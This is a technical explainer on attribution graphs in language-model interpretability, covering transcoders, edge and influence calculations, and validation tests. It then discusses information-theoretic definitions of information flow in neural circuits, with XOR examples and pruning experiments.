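The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and an error of 21.7%.

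Putting the transcoder's output in place of every MLP gives the replacement model. Errors in early layers change the input to later ones, so they can accumulate. In the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the score.)

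To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which adds two things:

1. They calculate the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, and add it back as a constant. Each of these constants becomes an error node.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the divisors of the normalisation layers at the values from the original run.

The local replacement model reproduces all activations and logits on that prompt exactly, but this is not evidence that the features are good. A transcoder whose features were all inactive would also reproduce them exactly, because its error nodes would contain the whole output of every MLP.

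### What adds up to what

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Between one feature and the next, everything is multiplication by fixed matrices. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

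where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight. The matrix J adds up all routes from the source's position to the target's through residual connections and frozen attention heads. A residual step leaves the vector unchanged, while an attention step multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight on this prompt. The target's input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

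For example, suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.5 and the following inputs:

| Source | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Feature P, same token | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature Q, earlier token | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Token embedding | | 0.3 |
| Error node | | −0.5 |
| **Sum** | | **3.0** |

Q's weight of 0.4 might come from an attention weight of 0.8 multiplied by 0.5 for the rest of the route. The sum exceeds the threshold, so the feature's activation is 3. Removing Q lowers the activation to 1.8, a drop of 1.2, which matches Q's edge. But removing P lowers the input to 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the activation drops from 3 to 0. P's edge of 2.0 correctly gives the change in the feature's input but understates the change in its activation.

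An edge therefore measures how much the target's input would change if the source's activation were set to zero while the frozen parts of the network stayed fixed. It does not measure the effect of changing the source to its value on another prompt. *FlyHack* (2026) compared the scores from two other attribution methods with the effects of changing every connection, one at a time, in a vision model based on the wiring of a fly's brain. Both methods ranked important connections highly whether the replacement value was zero, an average or a value from another input, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the replacement assumed in calculating them.

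The edge formula also works with other types of nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it with per-layer transcoders in a model that takes images as well as text.

### Influence along many steps

Edges give direct contributions, but a feature may affect the output mainly through other features. To rank nodes, Ameisen and colleagues combine all paths in an influence matrix, using the same scaled absolute edge weights as in their comparison of path lengths. In the example, the four edges become 0.5, 0.3, 0.075 and 0.125. If A now stands for the matrix of these scaled values, the influence matrix is

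$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

An entry of $A^k$ adds up the strengths of all paths with exactly k edges between two nodes. In an acyclic graph with n nodes, no path has more than n − 1 edges, so $A^n$ is zero. Multiplying out then gives

$$(I - A)(I + A + \dots + A^{n-1}) = I - A^n = I$$

so the sum in the second bracket is the inverse of I − A, and subtracting I leaves B. A computer can find B by inverting one matrix, without listing any paths.

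Taking absolute values removes the distinction between support and opposition. Suppose a feature s is the only input to two other features, one of which adds 2 to a logit while the other subtracts 2. Removing s leaves the logit unchanged because the two effects cancel. But in B, each path has strength 0.5, so s has an influence of 1, the highest possible. The scaling also discards absolute size, so a node's only input gets a weight of 1 whether it contributes 100 or 0.001.

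Because the edges into each node add up to 1, all influence on the output can be traced back to token embeddings or error nodes, neither of which has inputs. The replacement score is the share that comes from embeddings. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of a node's direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. In a chain from an embedding through two features to a logit, where each step gets 10% of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

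On a prompt about interviews with patent examiners, the cross-layer graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer graph had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37, probably because its paths are longer and errors enter at more steps.

#### The cost of pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Removed nodes count as errors, so completeness falls. These are the results for one prompt about an acronym:

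| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are even smaller, because the researchers group features by hand and leave out parts they consider necessary but boring. The researchers don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

Language models can do some of the grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model descriptions of the features in each graph. It produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Such a group shows that the graph contains features for the step, but only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on them.

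### Testing the graph against the original model

The transcoder learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, but it may compute them differently. Suppose two inputs u and v are always equal in the training text, and an MLP outputs u. A transcoder that outputs v has no error, but its graph has an edge from the wrong source. Changing u alone would change the output of the original model but not that of the transcoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which also penalises differences between the slopes of the MLP and the transcoder. In the example, the MLP has a slope of 1 in u and 0 in v, and the transcoder has the reverse, so the penalty would detect the mismatch.

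To check their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph from the original model on 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

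In this test, the researchers froze attention in the original model too, so a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost bound to match the edge. They point out that the indirect effects are the informative ones, where feature A affects feature C through feature B. Because influence has no sign, they also took the absolute value of each measured effect, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph correctly identifies effects as positive or negative.

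Another test compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same perturbation. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the size of the true change, a similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error probably came from a difference in the direction of the changes, not their size.

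Over more layers, the predicted direction of effects became gradually less accurate, and errors in their predicted size grew enormously. Larger transcoders had larger errors in size. The researchers suspect that freezing the normalisation causes these errors, because in the original model the divisor adjusts when the residual stream grows. The evidence therefore supports a graph's account of effects one or two layers later much better than its account of effects across a long chain.

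In case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually found the effects they expected from their graphs, but they often had to set features to large negative multiples of their original values to see them. Reversing the sign of a single feature that promotes acronyms with "A" as the next letter changed the answer only slightly, but the effect was clear when they set the feature to −5 times its original value.

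#### Tests by others

Two papers from 2026 repeated parts of this work in other settings. *DifFRACT* built attribution graphs for an image generator and tested them by removing features in the original model. It reports that its graphs captured the underlying mechanism about as well as Anthropic's did, although the two removal tests were not identical. The targets came from the paper's own case studies, so they may be easier than average, but the pairs of features within each graph were not hand-picked.

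*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested single edges between features that summarise whole turns of a conversation. It added a small vector along the source feature's direction and measured the change in the target feature's input. Across 36,000 interventions, the sign of the edge almost always matched the sign of the effect, with a match rate of at least 95% in every graph. This provides the evidence about sign that absolute values omit, but only for the 40 strongest direct edges in each graph.

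Some later work tests less. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) removes and amplifies features in the replacement model, with attention frozen. That can confirm which features the replacement model relies on, but not whether the original model relies on them too.

### Why the head attended there

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what a head copies but not why it attended to that position. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The 2025 graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name. It omits the induction mechanism that found the name, in which a head looks for the token that previously followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues write that for many prompts this omission makes their graphs essentially useless.

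Later that year, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Before the weights are scaled to add up to one, a head's score for a pair of positions is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ is the stream at the position that attends, $x_k$ is the stream at the position it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. If we write each stream vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

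$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \,\big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the first position, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the second. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracketed term is 0.5, this pair of features adds 3 to the score.

It also helps to know which heads carried each edge. With transcoder features this is hard to calculate, because an edge that spans many layers can run through chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer (one of the heads or the residual connection), which gives about 140 billion chains over ten layers, even before counting positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers.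 Each edge then passes through at most one head, and they can list each head's share of it. However, these edges also run through the real MLPs, so that part of the attribution is no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end responded both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. An earlier step had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name: features for first names on "Sally" interacted with features for titles on "Aunt", and heads copied the title across. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only from the input that certain heads used to compute where to attend. The model then predicted common aunt names instead of copying "Sally". This required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads. With the attention of the other heads frozen,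 fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

The same method showed that an edge can mean different things depending on which heads carry it. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, rather generic features on "banana" activated features that led to the answer. The difference came from the heads rather than from these source features. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds up all heads would not show which heads carried each edge.

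Positions also compete for attention. If two positions have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first position's share falls to 50%, although none of the terms in its own score has changed. Kamath and colleagues compute scores for every position, but someone still has to look through them to find the ones that matter.

Franco and colleagues include the competition directly by estimating how much each signal into a head affects the final attention weight, given all the other positions. Their method needs no replacement model. For the Mary-and-John task in Gemma 2 2B, its graphs average 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version that used only the unscaled scores. An automatic test rated 63% of the signals as interpretable in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

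One could also train a model further until its attention becomes sparse and easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this, but finds that the new circuits only partly match the original model's. Its graphs therefore explain the retrained model better than the original.

Frozen attention is a particular problem for tasks that depend on selecting the right passage. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions using retrieved documents. They built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset, merged the features at each token, and found longer paths and denser connections when the answer was correct. They interpret this as deeper and more distributed use of evidence. The difference may well help to detect errors, but because attention is fixed,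 the edges can't show why the model used one passage rather than another. The difference could also arise because harder questions produce both different graphs and more mistakes.

### Features that stayed silent

An attribution graph contains only active features, so it also misses some effects of suppression. Suppose a feature receives 2 from one source and −3 from another. Its total input is −1, so it stays inactive and has no node. If activating the feature would have changed the answer, the source that suppressed it was important, but the graph has no edge from that source to the feature.

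Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" are active unless features for well-known people or facts suppress them. To explain why the model makes something up about a person, one has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works when one already suspects what has been suppressed, but otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

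Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem. To separate useful virtual weights from accidental ones, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. This removes many meaningless connections. But if feature i always succeeds in suppressing feature j, the two are never active together, and the formula gives their connection a weight of zero.

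### Unexplained error

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. Enough of the graph often remains to identify a mechanism, but on unusual text it may not. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features for refusal at the end, but they could not trace what had triggered them. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to find out how the model recognises the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

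Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids reconstruction error. *ADAG* (2026) does this, with a modified gradient that leaves the model's output on the prompt unchanged and makes the contributions add up. The usual objections are that neurons are harder to interpret and that too many are needed. Ameisen and colleagues simply set all weakly active neurons to zero and found that transcoders did much better than neurons.

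*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) casts doubt on how general that result is. It separately measures how well a substitute matches each MLP's output (reconstruction) and how well the whole model works with the substitutes in place (replacement). Transcoders fell between two neuron-based methods on reconstruction error, but they moved the model's final predictions substantially further from the original than any neuron-based method did. A transcoder with low reconstruction error can therefore miss the parts of the output that later layers depend on.

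Another option is to split up the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that this gives a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. The advantage may come partly from training, since the new method was trained to match the model's final output and the transcoders were trained to match each layer. The paper also describes a check for any replacement, which compares the results when each substitute layer receives the original model's activations and when it receives the slightly wrong ones that earlier substitutes produce. If the substitutes carried out the same computation as the MLPs, the two results would be similar.

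## When can an edge be read as information flow?

An edge in an attribution graph represents a contribution to a sum. If that contribution is 2 on every prompt, it can't help a later component distinguish one prompt from another. Yet papers often describe circuit edges as flows of information. Barez and colleagues (2026) and Li and Subramani (2026) do so without specifying what the information is about or how to measure it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies Abnar and Zuidema's 2020 method, defines information flow, but only as flow within the rollout calculation.

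Information theory has stricter definitions of information flow. Under most of them, an edge can affect the output without carrying information about the variable of interest, or carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

### Information about a chosen variable

The entropy of a variable M measures how uncertain we are about it, in bits:

$$H(M) = -\sum_m p(m) \log_2 p(m)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between M and the value X on an edge is the average amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

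$$I(M; X) = H(M) - H(M \mid X)$$

The mutual information between M and X is zero exactly when they are independent. In the Mary-and-John task, M could be the repeated name. If each name is repeated equally often, M has one bit of entropy. If an edge had two possible values, one for each name, and matched the repeated name on 90% of prompts, whichever name it was, it would leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about M and so carry 0.531 bits of information about it. An edge with the same value on every prompt would carry no information about M, even if the model failed at the task without that edge.

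Conditional mutual information measures what X adds for someone who already knows Y:

$$I(M; X \mid Y) = H(M \mid Y) - H(M \mid X, Y)$$

If X and Y are both exact copies of a uniformly random bit M, each provides one bit of information about M on its own and none once the other is known. The chain rule relates these two quantities: $I(M; X, Y) = I(M; X) + I(M; Y \mid X)$. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't indicate an edge's direction, and it can result from a common cause as well as from a direct influence.

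Venkatesh and colleagues distinguish information about a chosen variable, which they call the message, from influence in general, which is one component driving another, whatever the content. The two can run in opposite directions. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a message, the number 5, over a noisy line, and Bob can reply over a perfect one. Bob receives 6 and reports it. Alice sends back the correction, −1, which noise changes to −1.5. Bob adds half of this to his estimate, which brings it to 5.25. Further rounds, with smaller corrections, bring it closer to 5.

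Neuroscientists often use Granger causality, which measures how much one signal's past improves predictions of another signal. Alice calculates each transmission from Bob's reports, so his reports predict her next transmission perfectly. Noise keeps her transmissions from predicting his reports perfectly. Granger influence is therefore infinite from Bob to Alice and finite from Alice to Bob, even though the number travels from Alice to Bob.

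### Two edges that are informative only together

Let M and Z be independent fair bits. Node A receives both and sends M ⊕ Z to node B, where ⊕ is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Node C sends Z to B. B takes the XOR of its two inputs and recovers M:

| M | Z | Edge from A: M ⊕ Z | Edge from C: Z | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
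| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the edge from A has the value 0, M is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true when it has the value 1. The edge therefore carries no information about M, and neither does the edge from C. But once we know one edge, the other determines M:

$$I(M; M \oplus Z) = I(M; Z) = 0, \qquad I(M; M \oplus Z \mid Z) = I(M; Z \mid M \oplus Z) = 1$$

The edge from A works like an encrypted message and the edge from C like its key. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that cryptography and network coding use such schemes deliberately. A neural network also needs only two neurons to compute XOR, since a XOR b equals ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) for bits a and b.

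Flipping either edge into B flips the output in every row of the table. But changing Z at its source flips both edges at once, so the output stays the same. Z has no total effect on the output, although each of the two paths from Z has a strong effect.

The result of activation patching depends on how the two runs differ. If they differ only in M, the value on the edge from A changes between runs and the value on the edge from C doesn't, so patching identifies only the edge from A. If they differ only in Z, patching either edge alone flips the output, but patching both leaves it unchanged.

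### Information that can't vanish and reappear

Venkatesh and colleagues wanted a definition of information flow under which, if no edge carries information about M at some time, no edge carries it at any later time. Their unrolled graphs treat a node's memory as an edge, so a node can't store information without an edge carrying it. Three definitions they tried fail this requirement.

The obvious definition, that an edge with value X carries information about M if $I(M; X) > 0$, has a problem in the XOR circuit. Neither edge into B meets this condition, yet B's output is M, so the information would have to disappear for one step and then come back.

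One could also accept an edge if it becomes informative about M given one other edge. This works for the XOR circuit but fails if there are two keys. Suppose three edges carry M ⊕ Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent fair bits. B can recover M from all three edges, but given any one of them, neither of the other two is informative about M on its own.

Conditioning on all the other edges fails for the opposite reason. Suppose two nodes each send M ⊕ Z to B, while C sends Z to B and keeps a copy in its memory. Every value has a duplicate, so no edge adds information once the others are known.

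The definition they settled on allows any selection of other edges. An edge E has M-information flow at time t if

$$\exists\, \mathcal{E}' \subseteq \mathcal{E}_t \setminus \{E\} \ \text{ such that } \ I\big(M; X(E) \mid X(\mathcal{E}')\big) > 0$$

where $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the set of all edges at that time and $\mathcal{E}'$ may be empty. In the circuit with duplicates, we can condition on one copy of Z and leave out the second copy of M ⊕ Z.

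This follows from the chain rule. Suppose there are only two edges at some time and neither has M-information flow. Then $I(M; X_1)$ and $I(M; X_2 \mid X_1)$ are both zero, so their sum $I(M; X_1, X_2)$, the information the two edges jointly contain about M, is also zero. The same argument covers any number of edges. The nodes at the next step receive only these edges and fresh noise, so their outputs contain no information about M either.

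Venkatesh and colleagues also prove the stronger result that if a node's output depends on M, at least one path from the input to that node has M-information flow on every edge. This property is desirable in a circuit graph described as information flow, but the simpler definitions don't guarantee it.

#### The choice of message

Which edges have M-information flow depends on M. Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes a four-point Fourier transform. If M determines whether the input is (0, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 1, 0), only the first and third outputs vary with M, and the edges that process the second and fourth inputs carry no flow. If M instead determines whether the input is a constant signal or one that rotates through the complex numbers, only the first two outputs vary, and a different set of edges carries flow. If M can be any four real numbers, every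 edge carries flow.

Two messages can also be hard to separate if they are correlated in the data. Suppose an experiment uses objects of two shapes and two colours. An object has the first shape and first colour with probability 1/2, the first shape and second colour with probability 1/4, and the second shape in either colour with probability 1/8 each. The first shape then has the first colour two thirds of the time, while the second shape has it half of the time. An edge that carries only colour therefore gives some information about shape. The same problem can arise when two properties tend to occur together in a set of prompts.

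### Keys, orphans and attempted repairs

In the XOR circuit, the edge from C has M-information flow, just as the edge from A does, even though Z is not computed from M. C receives no information about M, so the flow seems to start there. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan. In the circuit with duplicates, the copy of Z that C keeps in its memory also has M-information flow, because combining it with M ⊕ Z would reveal M. No node uses this copy, so deleting it would not affect the rest of the circuit.

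Flow isn't conserved either. Information can stop at a node, and a node can send the same information along several edges. Results about maximum flow through pipes therefore don't apply here, though they do in attention flow, which treats attention weights as capacities.

A follow-up paper by Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, examined three repairs. One traces paths back from the output and removes those that lead to orphans. In the XOR circuit this removes the edge from C, as intended. But suppose another node sends M and Z together along a single edge while A sends M ⊕ Z. The edge from A is uninformative on its own and adds no information to the pair, so it has no flow at that step. If the node that receives the pair then discards M and passes on only Z, the pruning keeps the path through Z and removes the later edge that carries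 M ⊕ Z.

Another repair uses a counterfactual definition: an edge counts if changing M while holding all other sources of randomness fixed would change the edge's value in at least one case. M ⊕ Z passes this test, but Z doesn't. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that this definition produces no orphans and still guarantees an unbroken path from input to output. However, it can include useless edges. If Z disappears from the system after A has computed M ⊕ Z, nothing can decode the message, but the edge still counts.

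The third repair conditions on functions of the other edges' values, such as Z alone from the pair (M, Z). It restores the edge that the pruning wrongly removed, but it still allows orphans. It is also impossible to compute in general because there are too many possible functions.

They also show that no amount of recorded data can replace the counterfactual test. Suppose one node generates a fair bit Z, independent of M, and sends M ⊕ Z along one route and Z along another. Then K = M ⊕ Z is also a fair bit independent of M, and Z = M ⊕ K. The recorded values therefore have the same distribution whichever of the two was generated as the key. Any definition that uses only recorded data must treat both routes alike, and it can't reject both without losing the path to the output.

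Neuroscientists can rarely run the counterfactual test, but it is easy to run in a language model. The network is deterministic, so the only other source of randomness is the rest of the prompt. The test compares two prompts that differ only in M and checks whether the edge's value changes. Activation patching with such a pair is a stricter test, because it shows an effect only if the edge's value changes and that change affects the output.

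### Interventional measures of information

Other definitions start from interventions. In 2008, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed setting a variable from outside and measuring the mutual information between it and its effects, so that a common cause can't contribute to the result.

Suppose we overwrite the edge from C in the XOR circuit with a random bit. B's output is a fair bit whether the random bit is 0 or 1, because M ⊕ Z is a fair bit. The measure compares output distributions, so it is zero, even though flipping the random bit would flip the output in every run. Ay and Polani's definition also has a conditional form, which gives one bit if we hold the edge from A at a fixed value.

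In 2013, Dominik Janzing and colleagues defined an edge's strength as how much the joint distribution of all the variables changes when you cut the edge and feed the receiver random values with the same distribution as the original ones. Each edge into B has a strength of one bit, because cutting it turns B's output from an exact function of M ⊕ Z and Z into a random bit. Cutting an edge this way is similar to ablating it with its value from a randomly chosen prompt.

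Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, use effective information (EI), the mutual information between sources and target when one sets all the sources to independent random values, with every value equally likely. For two sources, they define the joint part as

$$\mathrm{Syn} = \mathrm{EI}(X_1, X_2 \to T) - \mathrm{EI}(X_1 \to T) - \mathrm{EI}(X_2 \to T)$$

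For XOR this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, so the whole effect is joint. For an AND gate with two input bits, each input has 0.311 bits of effective information and the two together have 0.811, which leaves 0.189 bits for the joint part. Yang and colleagues draw the joint part as a hyperedge, a single edge from a set of sources to a target. An ordinary circuit graph can't show the joint part, which is one reason circuits with different edges can fit the same behaviour.

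Effective information assigns equal probability to every combination of source values, so it depends only on how the target responds and not on which inputs are common. In a trained network, most of these combinations may never occur in a normal run.

All three measures quantify influence between nodes, so one has to choose M as a source to learn about M. Setting M at random in the XOR circuit gives one bit of effective information about the output, and setting Z at its source gives none.

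### Does information flow predict the effect of an intervention?

An observational measure would be most useful if it let us predict which edges matter without cutting them one by one. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta et al., 2021) begins with two cases in which such a measure can't predict this.

In one example, a neuron has high M-information flow because its activation depends strongly on M, but it has no effect on the rest of the network because all its outgoing weights are zero.

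In the other, a neuron controls whether M gets through without carrying any information about it. Let M be a fair bit and W an independent variable that is 0 or −2 with equal probability, and let the output be ReLU(M + W). The output is M when W is 0, and 0 when W is −2. W has no M-information flow, whether or not we condition on M. But if we prune W, so that it always contributes 0, the information about M in the output rises from 0.311 bits to 1 bit. An attention head can contain a gate like this, because the tokens that determine where the head attends may be unrelated to the content it copies.

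#### The pruning experiments

To find out how often such cases matter in practice, Venkatesh and colleagues trained small classifiers on biased data. They tracked two messages: the correct label and a protected attribute, such as sex, that the network shouldn't use.

All outgoing edges of a neuron carry the same activation, multiplied by different weights, so they all contain the same information. The researchers therefore measured flow at each neuron V and multiplied it by the size of the edge's weight:

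$$F_M(V) = \max_{\mathcal{V}'} I\big(M; X(V) \mid X(\mathcal{V}')\big), \qquad F_M(E) = |w(E)|\, F_M(V)$$

where $\mathcal{V}'$ is any set of neurons in the same layer. They acknowledge that the weighting is a heuristic.

Both messages were binary and balanced, which made the information easier to estimate. For most of the networks, they trained a separate classifier to predict the message from the activations. If the classifier is right a fraction $a$ of the time on new data, the activations contain at least $1 - H_b(1 - a)$ bits about the message, where $H_b(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. An accuracy of 75% guarantees 0.189 bits, and 90% guarantees 0.531. They estimated the conditional quantities by subtracting one such estimate from another, and replaced negative differences with zero. The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound.

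They used three sources of data:

- **Synthetic data:** three features, two of them strongly biased by the protected attribute.
- **Census data:** 10,600 records from the Adult dataset, with high or low income as the label and sex as the attribute. They selected the records so that two thirds of the men and one third of the women had high incomes.
- **Handwritten digits:** 4 or 9 against 5 or 8 as the label, and odd or even as the attribute.

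For each task they trained 100 networks from different random starting weights. They then removed each edge in turn and compared its flow with the resulting change in accuracy or bias. A negative correlation means that removing edges with more flow caused larger drops:

| Network | Layer | Label flow and accuracy | Attribute flow and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one hidden layer of 3 neurons | 1 | −0.35 | −0.47 |
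| | 2 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer of 3 | 1 | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| | 2 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers of 3 | 1 | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| | 2 | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| | 3 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Digits, five hidden layers of 6 | 1 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| | 2 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| | 3 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| | 4 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| | 5 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

In the smallest networks, flow predicted the effect of cutting an edge moderately well in the early layers but poorly in the last layer, possibly because two output neurons encode the same answer and cutting one edge affects only one of them. In the digit network, flow and effect were almost unrelated. The researchers suggest that a single edge has little effect in a network of that size, but the network has only 30 hidden neurons.

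Some of the correlation may come from the size of the weights rather than from information. The flow on an edge includes the size of its weight, and cutting a large weight tends to have a large effect whatever the edge carries.

A second experiment used both messages together. The researchers gradually weakened the neurons or edges with the most attribute flow relative to label flow. They measured bias by how accurately one could guess the attribute from the network's output. On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by only 2. When they weakened the parts with the most label flow relative to attribute flow, accuracy fell and bias rose. On the census data, weakening randomly chosen parts gave results between these two, so the flow measure helped to choose targets. The digit network showed the same trade-offs, but only when the researchers weakened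 more neurons or edges at once.

These results support using information flow to choose which groups of parts to intervene on in a small classifier, but they only weakly support reading single edges as information flow in a language model. In a hidden layer of three neurons, each neuron has only four sets of others to condition on. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, so each has 2³⁰⁷¹ sets. Even a general graph with 30 edges at each time step has about a billion sets of edges. If one tests only some of the sets, a negative result doesn't rule out flow, and testing many sets on limited data produces false positives unless one corrects for the number of tests.

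### The trouble with continuous activations

The XOR example uses bits, but a neural network's activations are continuous and computed without noise. This makes it hard even to define mutual information usefully.

If X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a neuron copies it exactly, each decimal place of the activation provides about 3.3 bits about X. There are infinitely many decimal places, so the mutual information is infinite. It is finite for a message with finitely many values, such as which name occurs twice, but using such a message leads to a different problem.

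Suppose we record a neuron on 1,000 prompts and its activation is slightly different on each one. Within this data, the exact activation identifies the prompt and therefore M. The neuron then contains all the available information about M, and so does almost every other neuron. Under a literal reading of the definition, nearly every edge has M-information flow. The counterfactual definition has a similar problem, because changing one name in a prompt changes most later activations at least a little.

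Rounding the activations makes the result depend on how much we round. If a neuron's activation is 0.001 when M is 0 and 0.002 when M is 1, rounding to two decimal places gives zero bits and rounding to three gives one bit. The network might multiply the activation by 1,000 in its next layer, so even small differences could matter. Adding noise to the activations also gives finite answers, but they depend on how much noise we add, and the network itself has no noise.

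Training a classifier, as Venkatesh and colleagues did in 2021, measures what that type of classifier can extract. A linear classifier that receives M ⊕ Z and Z can get at most three of the four rows in the XOR table right. This 75% accuracy guarantees only 0.189 bits, although the two values together determine M. After a layer that computes their XOR, the same kind of classifier is always right and guarantees one bit, so the estimate rises even though the amount of information hasn't. Linear classifiers also did very poorly on the synthetic data in the pruning experiments, so the researchers used a non-linear kind there.

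The rise in the estimate may be more interesting than the true value for studying a network, because it shows that the layer has put M into a form that a later linear step can use. But this is a change of format, and it would be misleading to call it information flow.

### Why information can't increase along the residual stream

The true mutual information can never rise from one layer of a transformer to the next if we consider the whole residual stream. Let $h_\ell$ be the stream at all token positions after layer ℓ. The attention heads and MLP of the next layer take all their inputs from this stream, so $h_{\ell+1}$ is a function of $h_\ell$. The data processing inequality states that applying a function to a variable can't add information about anything else. Hence

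$$I(M; h_0) \ge I(M; h_1) \ge I(M; h_2) \ge \dots$$

Venkatesh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for all the edges at one time step of their unrolled graph. The result also holds with orphans, because the key alone adds nothing to the total.

The inequality doesn't apply to individual components. Suppose the residual stream starts with M, a first block f outputs 0 on every prompt, and a second block g copies what it reads. f's output contains no information about M, but g's output contains one bit, as the input did, because M reaches g through the residual connection that skips f. A later component can therefore contain information that an earlier one lacks even if an edge joins them, so that edge needn't be the route the information took.

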